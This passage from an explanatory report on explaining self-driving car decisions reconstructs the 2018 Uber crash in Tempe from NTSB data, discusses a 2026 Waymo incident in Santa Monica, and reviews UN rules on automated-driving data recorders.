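2. If the car can foresee an action that will surprise the passenger, explain it briefly beforehand.
3. If the information will still be useful later, wait for a pause in what the passenger is doing.
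4. If the cause is visible and nobody has to act, stay silent, but let the passenger ask.

The car also needs a way to tell which events are important. If they are accurate, action values could help, as they do in selecting video clips of an agent.

The case for silence is strongest on an ordinary trip, when the car may slow slightly dozens of times. Announcing each slowdown would interrupt a conversation or a film, and frequent messages make it easier to miss an important one. The main argument against silence is that the passenger can't tell whether the car has noticed a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. A small display of the road users the car has detected could show this without sound. Hamid and colleagues compared only speech and silence, so their study can't show whether a display would be enough.

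When the system can't establish the reason for a decision, it should arguably leave the reason out. After an unexpected stop, "The car has braked and is checking the road" is better than a confident claim about a pedestrian that another model guessed from the camera image. This suits a passenger in a self-driving car. For someone who is still steering, the result from Koo and colleagues is evidence against leaving out the reason, since the drivers who heard only about the braking had the most trouble staying on the road.

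## Reconstructing a fatal crash from recorded data

After a crash, investigators can spend months working out why a self-driving car acted as it did, while a passenger wants an explanation within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign legal liability, took 20 months to complete its investigation. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the software's decisions to within a tenth of a second.

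### How the software predicted movement

Uber's software detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras, then handled each object in four steps:

1. Classify it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. Give it a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
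3. Combine the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict its path.
4. If that path crossed the car's own, change the car's plan.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross, but only from the person's measured speed and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The second weakness was that the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Suppose someone walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second. After two seconds she has moved 2.8 metres sideways, which is strong evidence that she is crossing. If her classification changes at that moment, the software has only her latest position, which isn't enough to tell which way she is moving.

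### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Investigators used them to build this timeline (speeds converted from miles per hour):

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
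| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
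| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away but never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in its path, so that plan no longer worked, and the software recognised an emergency.

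Most of the rows look reasonable on their own. At 2.5 seconds, for example, the software had detected a bicycle in the next lane and predicted that it would stay there. A heat map of that moment might well have highlighted Herzberg and her bicycle, and an engineer could have concluded that the car had detected her and had no reason to brake. The engineer would see the error only by reading the rows in order, because the "stationary" object keeps appearing closer to the car's lane.

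The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same classification long enough to use some history, but it still predicted travel along the left lane, which was the wrong goal to assume for someone walking across the road.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow for a right turn on its planned route. It had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the rest of the log, the drop in speed looks like a late reaction to Herzberg.

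### One second without braking

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

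After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and plan to slow down gradually, even though harder braking would make the impact less severe. It did this 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

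The delay is the most striking detail in the log, but a rough calculation suggests that it wasn't the most important one. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. These are the approximate speeds at which it would have reached that point:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 63 km/h |
| No delay, original limits | 56 km/h |
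| No delay, braking builds up four times as fast | 37 km/h |

The last row uses the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash and assumes the same maximum of 7 m/s². Removing only the delay would have made little difference, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength under the original limit. But if the car had started braking four seconds before impact, it could have stopped in time with a steady deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of its maximum. The time lost to wrong predictions therefore mattered more than the one-second delay.

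### The operator and the company

The driving log contains almost nothing about why the operator failed to step in, so investigators used footage from a camera that faced her. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and one glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction then. Records from content providers showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

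The safety driver probably could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a test four days later, under the same street lighting, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague in Herzberg's position from 194 metres away.

The company's part lay in decisions it had made months earlier:

- It had moved from two people in each test car to one.
- It rarely checked the videos of its operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.
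- It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its software had no such goal for pedestrians.
- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling competing commands.

Volvo later simulated its system in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 km/h before impact in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

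The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking because anyone would lose vigilance after driving the same route uneventfully 72 times. He argues that the company that relied on the operator's vigilance should therefore not count as a mere contributor. More detailed logs would not resolve this dispute, since the two sides largely agree on the sequence of events and differ over how to rank the causes.

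### Why the log could explain the decision

Uber's software consisted of separate modules that passed readable results to one another. The path predictor used the label it received, "bicycle" or "other", so the log recorded actual causes of the car's behaviour.

Even so, the log was not a complete explanation. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its timeline. Investigators also needed Uber's engineers to explain the rule about tracking history and the purpose of the one-second delay. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and these records matched Uber's figures, but investigators had no independent check on the classifications, which came only from Uber.

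An end-to-end network would leave investigators with much less information. They might have the camera images, the car's motion and the path it planned at each moment. In Tempe, those paths would have shown that the car planned to continue ahead and then, 1.5 seconds before impact, to pass on the right, but not that the software kept losing track of how Herzberg was moving. Some networks also output a list of detected objects, but the planner may not use it, so investigators would have to rely on other tools.

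Engineers can replay a crash by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software. Uber did this with a newer version of its software, from September 2018, and reported that it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests the crash was preventable with the same sensors. The new version differed in several ways, however, so the test can't show which change made the difference. Uber also ran the test itself. Replay becomes less realistic as soon as the car brakes, because the recorded images then come from places the car would not have reached, so a simulator has to take over.

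**Altered inputs.** Investigators could remove the bicycle from the images, add a crosswalk or turn night into day, and see when the network starts to brake. With Uber's modules, they could test a suspected cause directly by keeping the classification fixed and rerunning the path predictor. An end-to-end network may have no separate setting for "tracking history", so they would have to guess which change to the images would have the most similar effect. If removing the bicycle made the car brake earlier, they would know that the bicycle mattered, but not whether the network had mistaken Herzberg for a cyclist or failed to recognise an unusual shape.

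A model that writes out its reasons might have stored "keep speed, vehicle in left lane" 3.9 seconds before impact and "keep speed, bicycle in left lane" at 2.5 seconds. Investigators could see from these two entries that the classification was unstable. But the text may not have influenced the path, and it would probably not show that the model had lost the object's position from a second earlier.

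### A child behind a parked car

A log like Uber's would only partly verify Waymo's account of a crash in January 2026, when one of its robotaxis struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child at once and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h.

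The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Investigators in Tempe wanted to know why the car did not respond to someone its sensors had detected, whereas the question in Santa Monica is about the seconds before the pedestrian could be detected. Investigators can use a log to confirm how fast the robotaxi approached the parked car, but to explain that speed, they need to know how the chance of a hidden pedestrian affects the speed the planner selects. They could rerun the approach with and without the parked car, or with and without the school, and see whether the planned speed changes. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not address the choice of speed, because it starts from the robotaxi's actual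 speed.

### What the law requires cars to record

UN rules call the recorder for automated driving a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It is separate from the ordinary crash recorder, which UN Regulation No. 160 covers. According to the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems already requires a DSSAD. The European Commission has planned to make Regulation No. 157 compulsory in the EU.

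Regulation No. 157 requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Some entries include a reason, but it comes from a fixed list. An entry might record that the system switched off because the driver braked, for example, but not why the system had failed to brake.

A broader regulation, No. 185, would cover automated driving systems in general. It is not yet in force, although headlines such as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) could give the impression that it is. The vote on 24 June 2026 only approved the text. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, six months after that notice,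 unless more than a fifth of them object.

UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, which the working group moved into an annex of the new regulation, describes a timestamped list of events, such as the system leaving the conditions it was designed for, and a continuous record of the car's movement and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. If the sensor information included each object's classification, investigators could use it to rebuild much of the Tempe timeline. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so investigators would depend less on the manufacturer's playback.

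The working group also agreed to make camera images mandatory, and a UNECE proposal sets the recording period from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, this period would have included the moment radar first detected Herzberg, but she becomes visible in the camera recordings only 3.6 seconds later, about two seconds before impact. Investigators with only the images might have wrongly concluded that the car had very little time to react.

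Neither the event list nor the continuous record is an explanation of why the software chose an action. According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, the recorder helps to answer the questions "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?"

The United States has not joined the agreement behind Regulation No. 185. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on a draft of the parallel text for countries outside the agreement, including how it might relate to future US rules. The engineering association SAE has published a standard format for such recorders, but only as a recommendation. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that without a human driver, the system "could be the only witness" to a collision.

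Under the new UN rules, the reasons for a car's decisions are more likely to appear in the manufacturer's paperwork than in the car's recorder. In minutes included in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring, safety management and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A design choice like Uber's one-second delay would belong in the safety case, where an assessor could question it before the car reached the road.
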